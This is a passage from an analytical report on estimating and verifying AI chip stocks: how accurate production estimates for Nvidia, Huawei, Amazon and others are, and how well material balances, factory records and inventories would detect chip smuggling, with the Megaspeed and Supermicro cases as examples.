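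Revenue also reflects only the chips that Nvidia has sold, so an inspector who relied on it would miss unsold inventory. About 700,000 H200s were in inventory at the start of 2026, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites in a separate study of memory.

### Checking the model against Nvidia's totals

In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced how many chips of the Hopper generation and its successor, Blackwell, the company had shipped outside China. Epoch AI compared those totals with its model:

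| Generation | Modeled | Announced by Nvidia | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

The two errors nearly cancel, which suggests that the model assigns some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. That would explain only part of the Blackwell shortfall. Blackwell chips cost more, so moving the revenue from 300,000 surplus Hoppers would add only about 200,000 Blackwells, and the estimate is 460,000 too low. Epoch AI also suspects that its Blackwell prices are slightly too high, because it used prices for chips in Nvidia's large rack systems and the same chips cost less when sold separately.

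A 15% error is unsurprising. The published intervals imply a standard error of 20 to 25%, so errors of 15% or more should occur at least 40% of the time.

But this was an easy test, because Nvidia publishes more than any other large chip designer and Epoch AI had seen Huang's totals before it settled on its price estimates. Those totals were part of the reason it raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025, which lowered the modeled count toward 4 million. The Blackwell comparison is more informative. If Nvidia had declared 2.54 million Blackwell chips and hidden the other 460,000, its declaration would have matched the outside estimate exactly.

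Nvidia's Blackwell total also depends on whether a chip means a die or a package. Each Blackwell package contains two dies, while a Hopper package contains one. Huang's slide counted dies, so it gave 6 million Blackwell GPUs rather than 3 million. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) repeated the figure as 6 million "units" and compared the 20 million units that Nvidia expected of its new generation with 4 million Hoppers. Counted in packages, the increase is from 4 million to 10 million, which is two and a half times rather than fivefold.

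Nvidia has not counted chips consistently either. In 2025 it announced a rack of its next-generation Rubin chips as the NVL144, after the number of dies, and in 2026 it renamed the same rack the NVL72, after the number of packages. If an agreement did not specify whether a chip is a die or a package, a company could truthfully declare half as many chips as inspectors expected.

### Google, Amazon and AMD

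Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which has TSMC make them. Google does not disclose how many it buys. Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors was $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year. After subtracting networking products and sales to Meta, Epoch AI attributes $7 billion to $7.5 billion of that revenue to Google.

Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of the die, memory, packaging and other parts (the bill of materials). The parts of a TPUv7 cost roughly $5,000, so Google would pay $10,000 at a 50% margin and $14,300 at a 65% margin. The assumed margin alone can therefore change the estimated number of chips by more than 40%. Other analysts' price estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

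AMD reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors as a single figure. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips made up 25 to 40% of that revenue in the second quarter of 2025, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. The upper estimate is 1.6 times the lower one. Dividing revenue by price to estimate the number of chips adds more uncertainty, because the MI325X, one of the main models, could have sold for anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000.

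Amazon provides a better test of outside estimates than Nvidia does, because analysts published their estimates before Amazon disclosed the number. In early January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It used satellite images of two large data centers and company statements about them, then scaled up by guessing their share of the total. On February 5 Amazon announced that it had slightly more than 1.4 million. Published intervals typically extend from the estimate by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so the lower bound would have been 1.7 million, still above the true figure. An inspector who compared the estimate with an honest declaration would have wrongly suspected Amazon of hiding about 1.1 million chips.

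Morgan Stanley had come much closer a year earlier. In February 2025 the bank used TSMC's allocation of packaging capacity to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis put 2025 production at about four times that of 2024, which would bring the two-year total to 1.4 million. One good forecast may be luck, but packaging is also a more direct measure of how many chips were made, because every Trainium2 has to go through it. The satellite method depends on how many of Amazon's chips are in buildings that nobody has photographed.

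### Huawei's output in 2025

Huawei publishes neither unit sales nor revenue for its Ascend chips. Estimates of its output vary more than those for any American company.

On June 12, 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei's production capacity for the year would be "at or below 200,000", according to Swarajya. Three months later, SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports that the market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 after the year ended. Epoch AI also collected estimates from Bloomberg and the brokerage Bernstein. Huawei's 910C chip is newer and faster than its 910B.

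| Estimate | 910B | 910C | All Ascend chips in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department (June 2025) | | | 200,000 or fewer |
| Bloomberg (2025) | | 300,000 | |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| SemiAnalysis (September 2025) | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI (2026) | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |
| IDC (2026) | | | 812,000 |

Three of these estimates are close to 800,000, but they are not all independent, because Epoch AI based its figure largely on SemiAnalysis's. The spread for 2024 was smaller but still wide. The Financial Times reported 200,000 910Bs, while Bernstein, SemiAnalysis and the Chinese outlet 36kr put the number between 400,000 and 450,000.

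The official American figure is the outlier. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025), Kessler gave it in response to lawmakers who feared that China was catching up, so the department had a reason to emphasize how well its controls were working. The figure may also have a narrower scope. Epoch AI suggests that it covers only chips made entirely within China, which would exclude most of Huawei's 2025 chips.

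SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC, despite export controls. In 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so the chips that Epoch AI estimates were made in 2024 and 2025 would have needed 1.9 million dies, or 2.4 million if a fifth were lost in packaging. The stockpile could have supplied all of them. Chinese factories may therefore have been able to make only 200,000 chips in a year when Huawei shipped 800,000.

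Revenue also supports the higher estimates. Wu, in *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*, puts Huawei's 2025 AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion. That is about $9,200 a chip if Huawei sold 812,000. If it sold only 200,000, the average price would be $37,500, far more than that of Nvidia's H100, a faster chip.

The mix of models matters as much as the total. Bernstein's count is 13% below SemiAnalysis's, but it includes far fewer 910Cs, which are two and a half times as fast as 910Bs. At commonly quoted speeds, Bernstein's mix comes to about 400,000 H100e and SemiAnalysis's to about 580,000, or 46% more. Epoch AI's central estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 450,000 to 620,000. That interval is surprisingly narrow, given that other analysts have put Huawei's output at a quarter of Epoch AI's figure, and it reflects Epoch AI's decision to trust one analyst.

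In absolute terms, though, the uncertainty about Nvidia's output is larger than the uncertainty about Huawei's. The 460,000 Blackwell chips missing from the Nvidia model would equal most of Huawei's 2025 output even if each counted as only one H100e, and each is considerably faster than an H100.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Estimates for 2026 are no closer together. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to double its output of 910Cs to about 600,000 (Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds, and the Wall Street Journal says Huawei expects to ship the same number. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* used 2 million as a "very aggressive" assumption. For 2025 it had assumed 800,000, which it described as double the highest public estimate, and IDC later counted slightly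 more than 800,000.

DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* (April 2026) forecasts that Chinese companies will together ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than half of them from Huawei. It puts growth at 136%, which implies about 900,000 chips in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million for that year. The two firms probably define "AI chip" differently, and an inspector who took one year's figure from each would find a jump or a shortfall unrelated to production.

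Huawei executive Eric Xu said in the fall of 2026 that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but the company's press release acknowledged that statistics on Nvidia's share were difficult to collect, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). In September, Huawei also acknowledged that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). If supply rather than demand limits output, counting parts should give a better estimate of production than counting orders.

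### Estimates from memory and other parts

The supply of the scarcest part limits how many chips a factory can make. For Huawei, memory sets a much lower limit than wafers do. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and finds that 20,000 would be more than enough for Huawei's needs. The upper limit implied by wafer capacity is therefore so high that it is almost useless.

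Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US export controls took effect. Epoch AI works out how many were left for Huawei at the start of 2026 with what amounts to a material balance:

| | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the stockpile (assumed to be 80%) | 10.4 million |
| Used in 300,000 910Bs, at four each | −1.2 million |
| Used in 610,000 910Cs, at eight each | −4.9 million |
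| Lost in packaging (assumed yield of 80%) | −1.5 million |
| Left for 2026 | 2.8 million |

At eight stacks each and the same yield, that is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. The result is sensitive to its assumptions because it is a small difference between large numbers. If Huawei received 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, the remainder would be enough for 150,000 chips. If it received 90%, the remainder would be enough for 410,000. Raising or lowering the packaging yield by ten points has the same effect.

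Epoch AI then adds up its estimate for 2026 from four sources of memory:

| Chip | Memory | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million |

Half of this total, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a press report of what Huawei plans to ship, not from counting parts. The total's match with Huawei's reported expectations is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Another 230,000 chips depend on smuggled memory. These are the 80,000 in the last row and 150,000 910Cs that use stockpiled HBM left over because Huawei used smuggled HBM in 2025. Epoch AI infers the smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors and calls this part of the estimate highly speculative.

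The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM depends heavily on two assumptions about timing. Published forecasts give the number of wafers that CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, will devote to HBM in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches that level only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions reduce the estimate by a factor of four.

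The revenue forecast for 2026 is also hard to reconcile with 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI considers $20,000 a reasonable price for a 950DT. At that price, 320,000 of them would bring in $6.4 billion of the $12 billion Huawei reportedly expects. The other 1.18 million chips would then have to sell for less than $5,000 on average. Either the 950DT is much cheaper, Huawei will sell fewer chips, or the revenue forecast is too low.

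Counting parts can also miss chips such as the 950PR, which Huawei designed around ordinary memory because HBM was scarce. An inspector who tracked only HBM would have missed half of Huawei's estimated output for the year.

The same approach gives a more reassuring result for Nvidia. From Nvidia's share of the world's HBM, Epoch AI estimates that it will make 5.9 million chips in 2026. Nvidia itself forecast 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, or 10 million packages, by the end of 2026, according to CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025*. It had shipped 3 million of those packages by October 2025. The remaining 7 million over 14 months come to 6 million a year, within 2% of the estimate from memory. However, the forecast was a plan, not a count, and analysts who estimate Nvidia's share of HBM have certainly seen it.

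Some calculations that look like a second estimate are derived from the first. Epoch AI calculated the total memory bandwidth of all the AI chips shipped by multiplying its own chip counts by the bandwidth of each model. Any error in the counts carries over into the result, so the bandwidth figure can't be used to check the counts.

### Cambricon and the smaller Chinese makers

Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer much smaller than Huawei, is listed on the Shanghai exchange and publishes exact unit counts. In 2025 it produced 127,673 chips and sold 117,436, according to the annual report that Epoch AI cites. IDC's count of 116,000 is within about 1% of the sales figure. No estimate of Huawei's output can be checked this closely, because Huawei doesn't have to report unit counts to shareholders as Cambricon does.

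Even exact counts can be hard to interpret. The growth rates in the report imply that Cambricon produced about 25,000 chips in 2024 but sold about 39,000. Epoch AI attributes the difference to small, cheap chips for devices outside data centers. Sales from older stock could also explain it, since the report gives totals for all product lines. For 2025, Epoch AI subtracts about 7,000 of the cheap chips and estimates that Cambricon sold 110,000 of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. Cambricon also made about 10,000 chips that it didn't sell that year, and these belong in an inventory even though they didn't appear in revenue.

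Epoch AI tracks only two Chinese designers, Huawei and Cambricon. By IDC's count, they shipped 928,000 of the 1.65 million AI cards that Chinese companies shipped in 2025. Alibaba's chip unit shipped another 265,000 and Baidu's shipped 116,000. Epoch AI believes that all the makers it omits, in every country, account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, which is plausible because many of their chips are slow. But in a count of chips made in China, leaving out 44% of the cards would cause a larger error than the uncertainty about Huawei's yield.

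### How much factory records would help

An inspector with access to factory records could replace most of these assumptions with counts. With ten-point errors in the packaging yield, the memory balance above gave a range of 150,000 to 410,000 chips. If Huawei's records showed how many stacks it had received and used, and established the yield to within one point, the range would shrink to between 267,000 and 293,000.

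The table applies the previous section's rule for lopsided intervals to a company that really made 1 million chips. It treats each range as a 90% interval and assumes nobody has falsified the records.

| What the inspector knows | Upper bound ÷ lower bound | Smallest detectable diversion |
|---|---|---|
| A typical published estimate | 2 | 500,000 chips |
| Exact revenue, with Nvidia's 2024 price range | 1.28 | 220,000 chips |
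| Exact parts used, with a yield of 79 to 81% | 1.03 | 25,000 chips |
| The final test result of every package | 1 | No statistical limit |

The last row is item accounting, with one entry for every chip. The remaining risk is then that records are falsified, and the yield is probably the easiest to falsify. With a packaging yield of 80%, a plant that finishes 1.5 million good chips also produces 375,000 rejects. If its managers recorded a yield of 75% instead, they could remove about 94,000 working chips from the books as scrap. Parts records would not reveal this, because a rejected package uses as many dies and memory stacks as a good one. Inspectors would have to see the rejects, test a sample and watch the plant destroy them.

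## Losing track of chips in shipment and resale

After its final test, an AI chip may pass through four or five companies before anyone turns it on. Each company usually knows its own supplier and customer but little about the rest of the chain. Smuggling to China provides the only large-scale real-world evidence of how many chips can disappear along the way. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers there, often without anyone noticing until much later.

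### From the designer to the data center

Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build Nvidia's chips into servers, then sell the servers to distributors, cloud companies and other buyers. The records get thinner with each sale:

| Company | What it normally knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Each chip's serial number and first buyer | Who bought the finished server |
| Server maker | Which chips are in which server, and who ordered it | Whether the buyer is acting for someone else |
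| Distributor | Servers bought and sold | Where its customers installed them |
| Cloud company | Servers installed, stored and sold | Where the servers it sold went next |
| Reseller | Its own supplier and customer | Where the servers came from originally |

Serial-number records no longer show who has a server once an owner sells it without telling anyone. When the US Commerce Department asked Nvidia how its chips had reached China, Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell to spot-check their customers in Southeast Asia, according to OODA Loop's *US prompts Nvidia probe into how chips ended up in China*. This request suggests that Nvidia's own records did not show where the servers were.

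A spot check can confirm that a customer has its servers on the day of the visit, but smugglers can pass one. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia required an on-site inspection of a broker known as William because the broker's $120 million order was so large. Epoch AI still counts 2,400 chips from this broker as smuggled. Nvidia might also see a chip's serial number again when its owner asks for a repair, but the owner of a smuggled chip has little reason to ask, because Nvidia says it services only authorized products, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*.

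Customs records provide a separate count, but each country's records cover only its own part of the route. In February 2025 Singapore began investigating several companies over servers that had passed through its port on the way to Malaysia. A month later its home affairs minister said investigators did "not know for certain" whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia (Fortune, 2025). According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the police could not rely on the companies' declarations and needed records from the countries where the servers started and ended their journey. They also wanted information from Supermicro, which gave limited cooperation. Part of the investigation was still open after 21 months.

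Some chips stay at their recorded locations while a Chinese company uses them over the internet. The American server maker Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, and the servers ultimately served Chinese customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba, according to a New York Times investigation that Asia Times summarizes. US law generally permits this remote use. A balance of physical chips would correctly count those servers in the countries where they are located, even though companies in China use much of their computing power.

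### Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, quickly became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg journalists used customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia to add up its imports through November 2025. They found at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, according to a summary on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC. Nvidia had meanwhile visited Megaspeed's sites and cataloged servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Together the two figures make a simple material balance:

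| Term | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening inventory in 2023 (new company) | 0 |
| Imports through November 2025 | 136,000 |
| Known exports, sales and losses | 0 |
| Book inventory | 136,000 |
| Found by Nvidia | 86,000 |
| Material unaccounted for | 50,000 |

The gap is 37% of the book inventory. Even if the balance had a standard error of 10%, or 13,600 chips, the gap would still exceed the alarm threshold of about 22,000 chips. Inspectors would have good reason to investigate, but they couldn't determine from the balance alone whether the chips are in China, in a warehouse or missing from a list.

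Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be. A month later it said it had inspected additional warehouses that held the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it had found there. Two of the eight data center operators Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). If those operators are right, even the figure of 86,000 is in doubt.

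Stanciuc also reports that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, which Bloomberg found was 50,000 too low. This may explain Nvidia's confidence, though it is unclear whether these are the same 50,000 chips. If they are, Nvidia may have compared its inventory with a sales list that already left them out, so the two would have matched. Inspectors using a manufacturer's delivery records as their outside source would have the same problem, because the manufacturer may not know what its partners sold.

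The gap could have several innocent explanations. Some chips may have been in storage until a data center opened. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) describes Megaspeed orders that US workers found still in boxes at a Malaysian technology park. Other chips may have arrived after Nvidia's count. Megaspeed brought at least 17,544 GB300s, a Blackwell model, into Malaysia in November 2025 alone, according to trade records that Stanciuc cites. If the import total includes them and Nvidia's inventory doesn't, the real gap is about 32,000.

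The mix of models makes these explanations less convincing. More than half of the imports were Blackwells, most of which had arrived over six months earlier, yet Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand in the data centers. If "more than half" refers to value, and a Blackwell cost about $45,000, as the GB300s did, Megaspeed imported at least 51,000 of them. Blackwells, its newest and most expensive chips, would then make up nearly the whole gap. A company would not normally leave such chips in boxes for half a year, though a construction delay could force it to.

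If "more than half" instead refers to the number of chips, at least 68,000 were Blackwells and no more than 68,000 were older models. But Nvidia's 86,000 would then include roughly 80,000 older chips, which is more than the customs records show. Either those records are incomplete or the two counts are in different units. A separate balance for each model, with serial numbers, would have revealed the contradiction immediately.

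Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and inspected it in June 2025, and that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, five months before the GB300s arrived.

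In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred. Singapore police concluded in February 2026 that they had insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had made false declarations. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

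### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected to Supermicro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. According to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*, the three allegedly arranged for $2.5 billion of servers to go through Taiwan to another company, where workers repackaged servers for shipment to China. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro.

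The $2.5 billion figure is the value of all the servers the intermediary bought. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of them in China, from shipments in April and May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that all the servers together contained about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, so $510 million worth would contain about 16,000 chips. But prosecutors also allege that the intermediary could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that smugglers diverted between half and all of the servers by value.

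The defendants allegedly used replica servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had left for China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The IAEA warns nuclear inspectors about the same kind of substitution, which a simple count would miss.

Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, as Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported. Sun also pleaded not guilty at first, but in October pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw's trial was due to begin in November, but Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that it will now start in March 2027.

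On December 8, 2026, prosecutors announced an expanded indictment that connects the case to Megaspeed. They accuse a new defendant, the Chinese executive Shuwei "Sam" Shao, of using front companies to hide that server orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Epoch AI had treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases because they appeared to involve different buyers and suppliers. The unnamed intermediary in the first indictment seems to be a different company, based in Bangkok, according to Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026). But if some of Megaspeed's missing chips came from Supermicro, adding the two cases together may count those chips twice.

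### Estimating the smuggling that nobody caught

In April 2026 Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate so far of how much computing power smugglers have brought into China. It began with 12 publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 and left out attempts known to have failed:

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | about 28,000 | about 28,000 |
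| Epoch AI's total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about 90% of the computing power, and no court has ruled on the full quantity in either case. The smaller cases are better documented but would hardly matter in a national balance. In one, a ring in the United States sought around 7,000 chips, according to The Wire China, and a plea deal indicates that 1,776 reached China.

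Epoch AI built two models from this and other evidence. The first, the diversion model, starts with the chips that allegedly left legitimate channels. It discounts them for false or exaggerated allegations, then divides by the share of all smuggling that has come to light. A simplified version of the calculation, using midpoints, goes as follows:

- If smugglers diverted three quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips, the 12 cases come to about 190,000 H100e.
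- Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which lowers this to roughly 150,000 H100e.
- If these cases are 25% of all smuggling, the total is about 600,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's full model runs many simulations with randomly drawn values for each uncertain input and gives a median of 530,000 H100e. The estimate depends far more on the share detected than on any other input. In the simplified version, raising that share from 10% to 60% lowers the estimate from 1.5 million H100e to 250,000.

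Epoch AI gives the 90% interval for that share as 10 to 80% in its main text and 10 to 60% in a note. The model probably uses the narrower range, because it fits the note's median of 24.5%. If the uncertainty is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the median is the square root of the product of the two ends, which is 24.5% for the narrower range and 28% for the wider one.

No data on chips support either range. Epoch AI drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that these crimes are a better comparison than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender through financial records also exposes earlier shipments. But large schemes are probably easier to notice than small ones. If so, investigators have found a larger share of smuggled chips than of smugglers, and dividing the number of chips found by 25% overstates the total. On the other hand,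 investigators may know of large cases they haven't made public.

The second model is based on the market for smuggled chips inside China. Selling them there is legal, so vendors advertise and talk to journalists. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 online stores. Following an earlier study, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors for that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Midpoints on a logarithmic scale would be 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in all. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which would raise the total to about 146,000.

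For 2025 it widens the range to between 20 and 200 vendors, because journalists published fewer counts. It also allows for larger sales from April to July, when the United States blocked exports of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips during those months, including almost $400 million through one seller.

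Epoch AI then averages the two models' results, simulation by simulation, and gives somewhat more weight to the diversion model:

| Model | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Upper bound ÷ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 9 |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million | 10 |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 5.5 |

The combined interval is much narrower than either model's own interval, because averaging often pairs a high result from one model with a low result from the other. This treats the errors in the two models as independent. If Epoch AI had instead picked one model at random for each simulation, the interval would run from about 200,000 to 1.9 million, nearly as wide as the resale model's. Averaging also raises the median, because occasional very high results in one model pull up the average. The combined median is therefore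 closer to 700,000 than to 530,000, even though the diversion model has more weight.

The two models also share some evidence. Five of the smaller cases appear in both of Epoch AI's case lists, and some of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale may have come from the alleged Supermicro scheme. The models' agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't justify narrowing the interval as much as agreement between two independent measurements would.

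### The earlier estimates from CNAS and ChinaTalk

Two earlier estimates give similar results. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling for 2024. Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares these figures with its own:

| | Earlier estimates | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
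| Chips in 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| Chips in both years | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100e in both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% interval for H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale model uses the CNAS assumptions about the number of vendors in 2024 and how much each one sells. If Grunewald and Fist overestimated a typical vendor's sales, all three totals are too high. Only the diversion model is a largely separate check, and it depends on the guess about how much smuggling has been uncovered.

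The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips. Epoch AI's chip count is 23% higher than the earlier one, but its H100e total is 47% higher because it assumes a faster mix of chips. It assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the Blackwell generation, whereas ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. Journalists found Blackwells widely available on the Chinese black market that year, which supports Epoch AI's assumption.

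### Trade records and later cases

Public records show far less smuggling than any of these estimates. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data. In September 2026 it reported that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million in about six months. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China from 2023 to 2025.

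At the universities' average price of about $30,000, those shipments would contain about 450 chips. Together with the 56 purchases, that is about 0.3% of the chips in Epoch AI's list of cases. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, and warns that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. The findings confirm that restricted chips continue to reach China by several routes, but they don't help determine whether the total is 300,000 or 1.6 million H100e.

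In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people accused of forging documents to hide server exports to China, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). Notebookcheck reports that prosecutors have not accused Nvidia of wrongdoing and that the allegations remain unproven. The case matters for chip accounting because employees of the chip designer and the server maker can influence the records that inspectors would want to rely on. By November, US authorities had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

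### How the known cases came to light

The 282,000 H100e in Epoch AI's list built up over two years, and nobody was keeping a running balance that could have revealed them. Investigators found them by following suspicious transactions, and reporters by interviewing brokers and collecting shipping records. The exception is Megaspeed, where Bloomberg compared imports with an inventory, but only more than a year after the Commerce Department had become suspicious for other reasons.

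Charges have often come long after the chips moved. Prosecutors announced the Supermicro case about ten months after the shipments of April and May 2025. In another case, reported by Fortune (2025), a ring allegedly sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and the charges became public in November 2025. Investigators had known about that ring earlier and stopped its third and fourth shipments. Even so, ten months is a large part of the few years that a chip is useful.

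A worldwide balance would probably not have detected the smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which implies a total of roughly 22 million H100e. If inspectors knew that total with a standard error of 2%, or 440,000 H100e, smuggling on this scale would equal 1.5 standard errors and would trigger an alarm 44% of the time. With a standard error of 20%, typical of published estimates, the chance would fall to 7%, barely above the false-alarm rate of 5%.

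Balances for individual companies would work much better. With a standard error of 10% on Megaspeed's imports, inspectors would have a 98% chance of detecting the loss of 50,000 chips. But they would need to know everything each company had received, including purchases through partners. The count that Nvidia gave US officials for Megaspeed was 50,000 chips short.

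## Counting chips in place, in storage, failed and retired

Once inspectors know how many chips a company received, they have to find them. Some are running in data centers, and others are in transit, in storage or under repair. The rest have left the stock because they broke or the owner sold or scrapped them. An outsider who can't enter the buildings can estimate only how many chips are running, and only indirectly.

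### The lag between sale and operation

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e of computing power, but not all of it was running. A chip usually counts as sold once the designer delivers it, often to a server maker that still has to build it into a server and ship it to a data center. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses a three-month delay between sale and use as its reference case. The chips running at the end of the year would then be those sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. With a six-month delay, the figure falls to 12 million.

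Each extra month of delay therefore adds about 1.3 million H100e to the apparent gap:

| Delay | Operating (H100e) | Apparent gap (H100e) | Gap as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 18.7 million | 1.3 million | 7% |
| 3 months | 16 million | 4 million | 20% |
| 4 months | 14.7 million | 5.3 million | 27% |
| 6 months | 12 million | 8 million | 40% |

An error of one month in the assumed delay changes the count by about twice Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025.

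There is little evidence on the true delay. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes six weeks to six months. Its main reference point is the cloud company CoreWeave, which reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of the year. Delays can also affect the whole industry at once. In early 2025, many cloud companies had received Nvidia's GB200 servers but reportedly could not use them for months because the racks had heating problems.

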